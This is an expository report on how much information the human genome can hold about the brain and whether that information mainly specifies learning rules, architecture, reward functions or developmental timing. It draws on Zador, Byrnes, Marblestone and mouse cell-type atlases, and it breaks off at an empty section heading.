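# What the Genome Specifies About the Brain: Learning Rules, Architecture, Rewards or Developmental Timing

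## The question and its four possible answers

The human genome, the DNA a person inherits from two parents, is about three billion chemical letters long. It directs the growth of a brain with roughly a hundred billion neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals, and roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Children aren't born knowing French, but they inherit something that lets them pick it up, which a cat in the same household lacks. What that something consists of is still an open question.

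The genome can't specify the brain's wiring as a list of connections, as Zador (2019) calculated in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. With 10^11 neurons, naming the target of a single synapse takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 synapses takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. Each DNA letter is one of four and holds two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, under a gigabyte. That is too small by a factor of about 600,000 (Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", which slightly overstates the gap), even if every letter encoded wiring and none encoded the strength of synapses. Estimates of the part of the genome that bears on cognition come to only a few megabytes.

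The genome of a small enough animal could list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so by the same arithmetic its full list would take about seven kilobytes. Its wiring is largely the same from one individual of an inbred strain to the next. Mammals need something shorter than a list, and Zador gives two examples of how short an instruction can be. One is to connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which wires a grid of any size. The other is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it as well as possible. He offers both as rules for wiring, but the first describes a layout, while the second describes a goal and leaves the layout to whatever process finds the network.

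Whatever the genome holds has to be compact and also produce some quite specific behaviour with little or no practice. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a spider builds a web soon after birth and a monkey fears snakes.

### Genes and brain regions

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads, usually to make a protein. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a neuron differs from a liver cell because it reads different ones. Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell reads, when, and how much. A cell type is a group of neurons that share a pattern of active genes, and usually a shape and a set of connections.

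Gene regulation also lets a short genome wire many cells. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel that this probably works through proteins that lead cells of one type to form a synapse when they touch cells of another type. Encoding that instruction takes the same number of letters whether ten cells follow it or ten million.

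Five brain regions come up often in this debate. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and perception, planning and language depend on it. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions. The cerebellum, at the back, helps coordinate movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base that regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes.

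In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sorts these regions into two groups. His learning subsystem comprises the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and related areas, which make up over 90% of the brain by volume. He hypothesizes that these areas start out producing nothing useful to the animal and improve only by learning within its lifetime. His steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hardwired and supplies reflexes, drives and the signals that train the learning subsystem. Whether the cortex starts out useless is a question for experiment, and someone who doubts it can still use these names.

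### The genome as a training program

Byrnes also compares the genome to source code, and the comparison is the quickest way to see what the candidate answers are. A machine-learning program trains a neural network: a large set of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, called weights. With a lifetime in place of a training run, a stripped-down version looks like this:

```
brain = build(regions, cell_counts, wiring)          # architecture
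for age in lifetime:
    settings = schedule(age)                         # developmental timing
    data     = senses(age)
    activity = run(brain, data)
    signal   = reward(data, activity)                # reward function
    brain    = update(brain, activity, signal, settings)   # learning rule
```

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. Here, evolution edits the functions over many generations, while running them during a single life changes only the contents of `brain`. The innate specification is the heritable information that shapes a brain apart from what the individual learns, so it is whatever the functions contain before the inner loop starts.

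A learning rule determines how a synapse changes strength, given the activity and chemical signals that reach it. In the program it is `update`, which engineers call the optimiser. In Hebbian plasticity, the classic example, a synapse changes according to how the activity of the neurons on its two sides correlates. If the megabytes mainly hold learning rules, then humans mainly inherit one or more good procedures for extracting structure from experience. Byrnes writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that his hypothesis would allow 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex, though he doubts that the cortex is like that.

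Architecture means which regions and cell types exist, how many cells each has, and how they connect before learning. It corresponds to `build`, the network definition. It also includes the starting weights and `run`, since a neuron's type largely determines how it turns input into output. Hardwired behaviour is architecture too. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another brainstem circuit for running away, so they can flee without having learned to. Zador's own answer is mostly architecture. In his view, the genome encodes wiring rules and recurring patterns of connection, and natural selection acts on these.

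The reward function is the innate circuitry that marks situations as good or bad for the animal and so trains the rest of the brain. Byrnes uses it to explain why a squirrel and a human end up so different if their cortices run similar algorithms. Roughly, the human brainstem signals a reward for high social status, and the squirrel's signals one for burying nuts. Marblestone told Patel of a hunch that researchers have neglected the reward function. Machine learning tends to train systems to reduce a mathematically simple measure of error, called a loss, such as the error in predicting the next word. Evolution may have produced a great many losses, with different ones for different brain areas.

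Developmental timing is the genetically set order and pace at which brain parts mature, become plastic (able to change with experience) and stop being plastic. Its counterpart is the training schedule (`schedule`). Most inventories don't list it separately. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) names three components that a designer specifies: the objective function, learning rule and circuit architecture. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) adds training data as a fourth. Byrnes puts timing among the hyperparameters, the settings that learning does not adjust. Marblestone includes it in the reward function, as losses that switch on at different ages.

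Timing still deserves its own heading, because changing only the schedule could change what a brain learns, even if the learning rules, architecture and rewards stayed the same. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) gives the example of a duckling, which first imprints a template of its parent and then uses the template to learn other skills, such as foraging. If imprinting were delayed until after the duckling learned to forage, it would presumably learn to forage less well.

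### A test for sorting cases

Which answer a finding supports depends on which part of the program an engineer would have to edit to reproduce the effect. Knowing which molecule is involved, or that a behavior is innate, isn't enough to decide. Zador cites deer mice, whose species differ in the length and complexity of the burrows they dig. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so the difference is heritable. But an engineer could reproduce it in `build`, by hardwiring a digging routine, or in `reward`, by making a long tunnel satisfying and leaving the mouse to learn digging by trial and error. Similarly, Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but contains no recipe for producing one. The bird has to learn its song, yet people would rightly call the song innate.

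Genes for dopamine receptors are harder to classify. Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release, and a receptor is a protein that detects such a chemical. Marblestone notes in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that the activity of some dopamine neurons is much like a reward-prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If a gene makes a receptor that sits at a synapse in the striatum and lets dopamine strengthen that synapse, the test assigns the gene to the learning rule, even though the dopamine signal is related to reward, because the receptor governs what happens at the synapse once the signal has arrived. Genes that govern which events make dopamine neurons fire belong to `reward`, and those that govern where the dopamine fibres run belong to `build`.

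An animal that fails to learn from food could have a fault in any of these three places, and its behaviour alone won't reveal which. Recordings from its dopamine neurons would help. If the neurons respond normally to food, the reward function is probably intact and the fault is downstream.

Some learning rules also have a goal built in, which makes `update` and `reward` harder to separate. Marblestone and colleagues observe that certain forms of Hebbian plasticity find the directions in which a neuron's input varies most, which is equivalent to minimising a particular error. No circuit computes that error, however. They also warn that one can write down a cost function for almost any dynamics after the fact, with little gain in understanding. It is therefore sensible to speak of a reward function only where identifiable machinery generates the signal, and to treat implicit goals as part of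 the learning rule.

A sensitive period is a stretch of early life in which experience changes a circuit more readily than it does later. The closing of the period counts as timing, even though something changes at the synapses, which looks like a change of learning rule. In the program, `update` can stay the same while `schedule` passes it a lower learning rate, so the genome mainly has to specify when to lower that rate. If the closing date depended on the animal's experience, as in engineers' schedules that lower the learning rate once the error stops falling, the edit would still be to `schedule`, but "genetically set" would describe the condition for closing rather than the age.

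The embryo also generates neural activity itself. Neurons fire before the eyes or ears deliver much input, and this firing can alter synapses. The case is awkward for the test because the line to edit is `data = senses(age)`, the one line that was supposed to come from the world. The nearest thing in machine learning is a first phase of training on artificial data. It is probably best to put the pattern of firing under architecture, since the circuit that produces it exists before the learning it drives, and to put the dates at which the firing starts and stops under timing. Where the order matters, the result is an innate curriculum, which means that the training material, or the limits on the learner, change in a set order as learning proceeds. Competence on the day of birth therefore does not prove hardwiring. Byrnes allows that the learning parts of the brain may already have been at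 work in the womb.

### A dispute over proportions

Nobody in this debate thinks the genome specifies only one of the four. A reward signal can't train anything without a learning rule to act on it, and both need cells to run on. The fruit fly shows how closely the four can mix. Its mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, receives input from about twenty types of dopamine neuron, each serving its own compartment. According to Marblestone and colleagues, genes specify some of the wiring in the fly's smell pathway precisely, some is effectively random, and learning sets the rest. They suggest that evolution benefited from keeping optimisers and cost functions separate, because an improvement to a shared optimiser would help the whole cortex, while a change to one area's cost function would not affect other areas. They leave open whether brains have that separation.

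The dispute is over what the genome mainly specifies, and "mainly" can refer to how much of the genome an ingredient takes up or to how much of human ability depends on it. These two measures may differ greatly. Marblestone observes in the interview that the code for a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is about as long for eight layers as for three. Similarly, changing a few letters in the genome could produce a much larger cortex.

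The size of the reward function depends on what is counted as part of it. Patel argues that rewards need little storage, because a reward function is a single line in the programming language Python and a thousand such lines take up little room. But a line such as "reward the animal when a friend is near" relies on other code to recognise a friend, and that code has to be written too. Marblestone agrees that the steering subsystem needs its own innate vision, hearing and touch, and expects much of the genome's capacity to go there. A detector that exists only to trigger a reward fits the definition of a reward function, but one that also triggers a reflex serves both the reward function and the architecture. Anyone counting megabytes has to state how they divide such detectors between the two. The steering subsystem also includes circuits that may never train anything, such as the one that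 sends a mouse running from a bird, so "steering subsystem" and "reward function" are not synonyms.

The answer matters for AI forecasts because it bears on what engineers still have to find. Marblestone argues in *Asterisk* that AI research has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals. If human ability rests mostly on a learning rule nobody has yet written down, progress could depend on a single discovery. If it rests on thousands of specific rewards or a long developmental schedule, the remaining work is quite different, and machines might not need most of it.

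## What fits into a few megabytes

Nobody has measured how much of the genome bears on cognition. The figure of a few megabytes comes from multiplying a series of estimates, of which the first few are based on data and the rest are guesses.

### From 775 megabytes to about three

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. At two bits each, that makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. In the interview with Marblestone, Patel put the size at 3 gigabytes, which would be right for a text file that uses one byte per letter. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

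Most of those letters can apparently change without harm, and geneticists use this to estimate how many matter. If a mutation damages something useful, its carriers leave fewer descendants and the mutation tends to vanish. Geneticists call this purifying selection, and they call DNA constrained if it has changed less than chance would predict.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, studied insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. In DNA that does nothing, these fall more or less at random, so one can predict how often two neighbouring ones should lie a given distance apart. When the team compared the genomes of two mammals, they found far more long stretches without any insertion or deletion than predicted, and from the excess they calculated how much DNA there is in which such mutations do harm. They repeated this for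 closer and more distant pairs of species, extrapolated to the present day, and estimated that 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%) is constrained, which is about 64 megabytes.

Newer estimates are mostly a little higher. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a comparison of 240 mammal species found at least 332 million constrained letters, or 83 megabytes. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* infers that mutations are harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the letters outside protein-coding DNA. Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, counted only letters that individually show strong constraint and found about 101 million, or 25 megabytes. The choice among these estimates hardly matters here, because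 the later steps are much less certain.

ENCODE, a consortium that catalogued biochemical activity across the genome, gave a far larger estimate. It labelled about 80% of the genome functional, which would leave 620 megabytes. Rands and colleagues object that this share depends on the choice of assays and cutoffs. Grens reports a separate argument, based on fertility, in *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*. Every generation brings new mutations, and the harmful ones disappear only because some of their carriers fail to reproduce. The more of the genome is functional, the more children couples need to keep the population going, and at 80% the average couple would need about 15. The same reasoning puts the functional share at no more than 25%, or 194 megabytes. This limit is looser than the one from constraint but rests on different evidence.

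To get from 64 megabytes to a few takes three more steps, and no data set fixes any of them.

| Step | Multiply by | Remainder | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome, two bits a letter | | 775 MB | Sequencing |
| Letters under constraint | 0.082 | 64 MB | Rands and colleagues |
| Letters that bear on the brain | 0.5 | 32 MB | Assumption |
| Letters that shape what the brain computes, as opposed to keeping its cells alive | 0.2 | 6.4 MB | Assumption |
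| Allowance for redundancy | 0.5 | 3.2 MB | Assumption |

The first assumption, that half the working genome concerns the brain, is a popular round number. The next row uses a fifth because neurons have the same basic needs as other cells. Marblestone told Patel that humans have a lot in common with yeast, because much of any genome goes toward getting energy, recycling waste and replicating. He said he did not know how many megabases (millions of letters) the brain's innate circuits take up. The last assumption allows for constrained letters that carry less than two bits. For example, several three-letter codes stand for the same building block of a protein, so one letter can often replace another with no effect.

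Doubling all three guesses gives about 26 megabytes, and halving them all gives about 0.4. "A few megabytes" is therefore best read as a range from several hundred kilobytes to a few tens of megabytes.

Two older estimates fall in the upper part of that range. According to a reader's comment on Slashdot (2010), the futurist Ray Kurzweil reasoned that the genome's 800 million bytes could be compressed losslessly to 50 million, and he assigned half of that to the brain. He equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Lossless compression by a factor of sixteen is a bold assumption. His 50 million bytes are close to the 64 megabytes above, but that constraint-based figure comes from discarding most of the letters, not from lossless compression.

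In the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen estimates how much genetic information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. Human and chimp DNA differ at roughly 125 million letters, which hold 250 million bits. He assigns half to the brain, "for the sake of argument", and gets 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. But most of the differing letters probably have no function, like most of the genome. If only 8.2% of them matter, the estimate falls to 1.3 megabytes. Both figures leave out whatever the two species share. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference, but concedes that the key to intelligence might lie in the shared part.

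The biologist PZ Myers rejects this way of counting in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010), arguing that the genome is a seed of information and that the many interactions it sets off progressively add more. He is right that development adds information. Some of it comes through the senses, which is learning. Some is chance, such as which of two similar neurons a growing fibre happens to meet, and offspring don't inherit it. The rest comes from the physics and chemistry by which proteins fold and cells move, which are the same for a human and a mouse. Given all of these, n bits of DNA can distinguish at most 2^n innate specifications, so the bound still holds. Myers's objection is stronger against Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code. A programmer has no living cells to run the genome on and might need a much longer program, or a much shorter one if most of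 the biology turns out to be irrelevant.

### The argument for wiring rules

Zador uses the small size of the genome in an argument about what is in it. Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Many animals are competent too early for learning to explain it. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt.
2. Behaviour that doesn't come from learning comes from wiring that exists before learning, including the strengths of the connections.
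3. A mammal's genome is far too small to list that wiring.
4. So the genome must hold compressed rules for producing the wiring, and evolution selects among these rules.

To support the first premise, he compares children with image-recognition systems. One such system trained on more than 10^7 labelled examples. A year has about 10^7 seconds, so a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many labels. Learning without labels could draw on far more data. But many animals can function within 10^5 seconds of birth, or little more than a day, and he doubts that even a very clever algorithm could learn enough in that time. He also argues that evolution can favour innate skill. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first species has the advantage,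 because more of its young survive that month. The rival can have the advantage if learning leads to a higher final level, as it may where the environment changes within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

Zador calls the limit in the third premise the genomic bottleneck, and he suspects that it's useful. Short rules can't cover every special case, so they may generalise better, much as a statistical model with few parameters is less likely to fit noise. As evidence that the limit isn't forced on us, he points to much larger genomes, such as that of the marbled lungfish, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's DNA may have no function, like most of ours. If the argument from fertility is right, the limit is the number of letters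 that selection can keep in working order, and a longer genome doesn't raise that number.

The argument is weakest in what it concludes from step four. The first premise fits colts and spiders better than people, who, as Zador himself says, spend unusually long learning. Every theory of the brain also needs wiring rules, since even a general learner's neurons must be connected in some arrangement. Showing that the genome cannot hold a complete list of connections therefore does not settle whether its rules build finished behaviours or a learner.

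A supporter of the reward answer can therefore accept all of his numbers. Patel offered one-line reward functions to explain how so small a genome could produce so capable a brain. In the same interview, Marblestone added a reason why a short reward rule can have wide effects. The genome might specify a crude detector for small dark things that skitter toward the body, and a flinch that the detector sets off. A learning area such as the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in fear, could then learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex represents at the time. After some experience, the word "spider" would be enough to set off the prediction, even though the genome specified only the detector and the flinch. On this account, which Marblestone takes from Byrnes, evolution has to anticipate which variables matter, such as threats or friends, and supply rough cues for finding them,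 but it doesn't have to anticipate every concept a person will acquire.

### What each ingredient would cost

The following table gives rough estimates of how much information the genome would need to specify learning rules, architecture, rewards or developmental timing. Every input is invented, though cell censuses have found thousands of cell types in the brain.

| Ingredient | Invented inputs | Size |
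|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | 100 parameters of 16 bits | 200 bytes |
| Architecture: connections between cortical areas | 180 areas, 3 bits for each ordered pair | 12 kB |
| Architecture: connections between cell types | 5,000 types, 100 partners each, 16 bits a partner | 1 MB |
| Reward function | 1,000 rules of 100 bytes | 100 kB |
| Developmental timing | 10 settings of one byte for each of 5,000 types | 50 kB |

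The four ingredients total about 1.2 megabytes, so they all fit into 3.2 megabytes. They would not fit into 0.4 megabytes, the bottom of the plausible range, and the wiring of cell types would have to take up less space.

A store of learned synaptic strengths can't fit under any of these budgets. At one bit for each of 10^14 synapses, it would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the whole genome. This rules out only strengths that follow no short rule and are about as numerous as the brain's synapses. An innate detector with 10,000 connections at one byte each takes just 10 kilobytes, so the genome could hold quite a few of them.

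Wiring between cell types makes up 86% of the total, and the invented inputs are kind to it. Naming one type out of 5,000 takes 13 bits, which leaves 3 bits to describe the connection. The table also assumes that each type has only 100 partners and that the genome spends nothing on the rest. Lachi, Huang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, use a fuller description in their simulated genomes, which the compression experiments later in this report put to work. For a neuron a of type i and a neuron b of type j, they draw the strength of the connection at random from a bell curve:

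W_ab ~ Normal(μ_ij, σ_ij²)

The genome stores one mean μ and one spread σ for each pair of types, so the number of stored values grows with the square of the number of types. With 5,000 types, there are 25 million pairs. At one byte per value, they take 50 megabytes, which is nearly the entire constrained genome.

Real DNA is also a less efficient code than the one assumed in the table. A protein of 500 amino acids takes 1,500 letters of DNA, or 375 bytes. If each of the table's 500,000 connections between types relied on its own matching pair of proteins, those proteins would take up 375 megabytes. Cells must therefore reuse a modest set of proteins in many combinations, so evolution can't add special-purpose connections as freely as a programmer adds lines to a file.

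If each of the 1,000 rules in the reward row needed its own 10-kilobyte detector, rewards would take 10 megabytes and become by far the largest item. Patel's one-line reward function takes little space only when many rules share the same few detectors. Learning rules can also take a lot of space. At 200 bytes each, the 50,000 different algorithms that Byrnes's hypothesis would permit in the cortex would take 10 megabytes. The budget is therefore some evidence against that extreme, but the three guesses are too uncertain to exclude it.

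Any specification shorter than that would fit. A bit count limits the length of a specification but doesn't determine its contents. Three megabytes could hold everything in the table, or a single learning rule and about 300 innate detectors.

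## Where the brain's cell types are concentrated

The number of cell types in each brain region gives a hint about how the genome's few megabytes are used, which a count of bits can't show. Neurons of the same type can share instructions, but each additional type needs some of its own. A region with many types therefore probably has a longer description in the genome than even a much larger region with few.

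When several teams counted cell types across the whole mouse brain in 2023, they found the most variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types, as Chen and Macosko recount in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026).

### How to count cell types

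A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, so its RNA shows which genes those are. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, isolated cell nuclei, which hold the DNA and newly made RNA, from 92 sites in the brains of 55 mice. They sequenced the RNA of each nucleus separately and, after discarding poor samples, had profiles of 4.39 million nuclei. A program repeatedly split the nuclei into groups with similar profiles, stopping when fewer than three marker genes distinguished the new groups. This produced 4,998 final groups, called clusters, 97% of which consisted of neurons.

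Isolating nuclei destroys the tissue, so the team needed a second experiment to locate each cluster in the brain. They took thin slices of another mouse's brain, recorded the RNA at beads 10 micrometres wide, and matched each bead to the clusters. This gave locations for 1,937 of the clusters. In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead used fluorescent probes that light up the RNA of more than 1,100 chosen genes in intact slices. They imaged about 10 million cells from four mice.

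A cluster is a statistical group of cells, and the number of clusters depends on how many cells a team samples and how strictly it separates the groups. Earlier studies of 500,000 to 700,000 mouse cells found only several hundred clusters. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sampled about 7 million whole cells from 317 mice and kept 4 million. They found 5,322 clusters, generally treating two clusters as separate only if at least eight genes were on in one and off in the other.

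That is close to the total that Langlieb and colleagues found, but the two teams used different thresholds, so the agreement is weak evidence that the brain has about 5,000 natural types. Zhang and colleagues used the clusters that Yao and colleagues had defined, so their study doesn't provide a third count. They found 5,275 of the 5,322 clusters in intact tissue, which suggests that few are artefacts of breaking the brain apart.

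Some clusters may still not be true cell types. Yao and colleagues held back some of their cells and had a program assign them to clusters. It correctly assigned about 87% of the cells in a typical cluster, compared with 98% in a typical subclass, one of 338 broader groups. A cluster may also reflect a cell's condition, such as its response to stress, and Langlieb and colleagues leave open how many of their clusters would change with an animal's experience. Gene activity alone also doesn't establish a neuron's shape or electrical behaviour. Earlier atlases didn't show how densely types defined by all three properties fill each part of the mouse brain, so Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*.

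### The count by region

The neuron clusters that Yao and colleagues found divide roughly as follows. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. "Hindbrain" here means the lower brainstem, without the cerebellum.

| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory, in the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory, in the same areas and in the striatum, pallidum and septum | 1,051 |
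| Both kinds, in the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, in the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons, in the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory, in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Some clusters appear in two rows, so the numbers add up to more than the 5,205 neuron clusters in the atlas. The table does not include the granule cells of the cerebellum.

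The last two rows hold 2,471 clusters, or 47% of the total, with only a small share of them in the cerebellum. Excitatory neurons of the cortex and related structures account for 10%, although this tissue has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major division and supplied far more of the sampled cells. The cerebellum also has few clusters for its number of neurons. Langlieb and colleagues, who defined their clusters independently, counted how many types account for 95% of the mapped beads in each structure. They found the most in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

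Technical problems could bias the comparison in either direction. Midbrain and hindbrain tissue is hard to take apart without damaging the cells, especially large neurons, so Yao and colleagues may have missed types there. To compensate, they added nuclei from these regions and loosened the threshold for a few mixed hindbrain clusters, which raises the count. Neither problem probably created the pattern, since the other team used nuclei and a different threshold and also found the most types in these regions.

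The brainstem has a wide variety of cell types partly because they differ from place to place. The brainstem and hypothalamus contain many small structures, and Langlieb and colleagues could place 60% of their mapped clusters in three or fewer divisions of this scale. The cortex is more uniform from area to area. Yao and colleagues found that a single cortical area contains more clusters than many brainstem structures, but neighbouring areas share most of their clusters, so the cortex's total stays modest.

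Differences between places are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues counted the neuron subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours, and this number was also highest in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

The human data are coarser. According to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, Siletti and colleagues profiled more than 3.3 million cells from over 100 sites in three adult human brains and sorted them into 31 superclusters. These categories are very broad, so the number of superclusters can't be used to tell whether people have fewer cell types than mice. The review *Neural cell diversity in the light of single-cell transcriptomics* notes that neuronal diversity differs between regions of the human brain too. The argument in the next few paragraphs, however, is based on counts from mice.

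### Replication and diversification

Chen and Macosko, who both worked on the atlas by Langlieb's team, argue that the uneven distribution reflects the division between Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems. They plot the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain against its number of neurons and describe the relation as a power law:

T = c × N^a

Here T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons, and c is a constant. The exponent a determines how quickly the number of types grows with the number of neurons. A region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types if a were 0.2, and 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

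According to the preprint, the exponent is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem here includes the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum. The two example values are invented, since the preprint describes the exponents as low and high without estimating either in its text.

In their view, evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying its parts. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist of many copies of a few units, and adding copies lets an animal store more of what it learns, much as extra weights do for an artificial network. What a patch of cortex comes to represent depends mostly on its inputs, so the patches for music and faces don't need different cells. Modest differences between areas, mainly in the proportions of cell types, would adjust the settings of a shared learning algorithm. As support, they point out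 that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, which they attribute to cells dividing more often before becoming neurons.

They think the steering subsystem grows by diversification, like the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where each special case needs its own code. To swallow food, for example, an animal needs a circuit in the medulla that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing so that food does not enter the airway. A second copy of this circuit would not help the animal cough or vomit, because each of those tasks needs different inputs, outputs and timing and, in their view, different cells.

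The preprint is a review article that has not gone through peer review. Its acknowledgements thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help during the writing, and Marblestone for conversations, so its agreement with them is not independent support for their view. The cell counts are better evidence, because the teams gathered them for general use. Hongkui Zeng, a co-author of the atlas by Yao's team, told The Scientist in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that her group had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex.

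The claim about the learning subsystem is better supported than the claim that the exponent is above 1. If a large brainstem region were just two small ones side by side, each with its own types, it would have twice the neurons and twice the types, so the exponent would be exactly 1. A higher exponent requires larger regions to have more types per neuron, and whether they do may depend on where anatomists draw the boundaries. The comparison is also between regions of one species, so it can't show what happens when a particular region grows over evolutionary time. That would require counting types in the same region of small and large brains.

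Researchers also disagree about how distinct the steering types are. Chen and Macosko call most of them highly discrete. Yao and colleagues counted the genes that differ in activity between each pair of clusters within a region, and found fewer differences in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. On this measure, the brainstem has many similar types, while the cortex has fewer, more distinct ones. Both descriptions could be true, since two clusters can differ cleanly in a few genes and match in the rest. But a type that varies only slightly from its neighbour probably needs only a short additional instruction, so the number of types may exaggerate how much of the genome the brainstem takes up.

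The two groups also suggest different evolutionary histories. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the types serving survival are ancient and have changed little, while those serving learning and cognition have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think selection keeps favouring new steering types, and they cite evidence that the midbrain has gained some in recent evolution. Researchers can't choose between these histories using an atlas of only one species.

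### Why innate circuits might need more types

In Marblestone's account of wiring, surface proteins lead one type of cell to connect to another, which would explain why steering circuits need so many types. Suppose the neurons that detect skittering things and should trigger a flinch lie beside neurons that detect salt and should trigger licking. If both groups carry the same surface proteins, a growing fibre could connect to either one, and the animal may flinch at salt. The genome can prevent this by giving each group a different molecular label. The receiving end needs labels too, so that the fibres reach the right muscles.

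Neurons in a learning circuit can start out interchangeable. If experience determines which of them respond to faces and which to tools, the genome doesn't have to specify this in advance. It only has to provide the cell types needed to build the circuit, such as cells that pass signals on, cells that inhibit their neighbours, and cells that carry the output elsewhere.

The retina fits this account. Chen and Macosko describe dozens of retinal neuron types in precise, stereotyped circuits, with individual types often performing a single computation. The retina also shows that a large set of types can serve sensory processing without involving reward. Sex differences offer a smaller piece of evidence. Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters whose cells came mostly or entirely from one sex, mainly in parts of the pallidum, amygdala, hypothalamus and hindbrain. We would expect to find such clusters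 there if innate differences in mating or parental behaviour depended on particular cells. However, sex hormones could also produce these clusters by changing gene activity in cells that are otherwise wired alike.

The number of cell types in a region doesn't reliably show how much of its wiring is innate, whether that number is high or low. A rule like Zador's "connect to your four nearest neighbours" gives identical cells different partners because they are in different positions. A region with few types could therefore still have a good deal of innate structure.

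Conversely, two cell types may differ mainly in the chemicals they release and only slightly in their connections. The genes for oxytocin and vasopressin, for instance, are highly active in only one or a few clusters. An animal needs cells that make these hormones whether or not the cells have unusual wiring. So some of the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus may exist because it regulates hormones.

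### Cell types are not bits

Cell-type labels take up little of the genome, because cells can combine a few genes in many ways. Langlieb and colleagues searched for the smallest set of active genes that would identify each type. They found one for 93% of the types, with a median size of three genes. Many of these genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off.

There are about 25 million ways to choose three of the 534 transcription factors that Yao and colleagues used as markers, so specifying one combination takes about 25 bits. Labels for all 5,322 clusters would fit into 17 kilobytes, about half a percent of the 3.2 megabytes estimated earlier for the brain's specification. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the DNA that switches on the right combination in the right place, and the three genes that identify a cluster may not be the ones that control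 its cells' development.

The genome's specification of each type can take more room. At the 200 bytes of wiring per type assumed in the earlier estimate, the 2,471 clusters in the last two rows of the table would take about half a megabyte, and the 517 excitatory clusters of the cortex and its relatives about a tenth of a megabyte. These figures count the full 200 bytes for every type, as if the genome specified each one from scratch.

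The fruit fly suggests that the number of cell types in a brain is a poor measure of how much its genome has to specify. Anatomists have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,000 types, which is more than either mouse atlas contains. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the fly types are based largely on shape and connections, but even a brain as small as a fly's can evidently have thousands of types. These types build on fewer than 200 ground plans, basic forms that related neurons share, so each plan serves at least 40 types on average. A compact genome could encode each plan once and then encode how its variants differ.

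### Rewards, reflexes and the cortex

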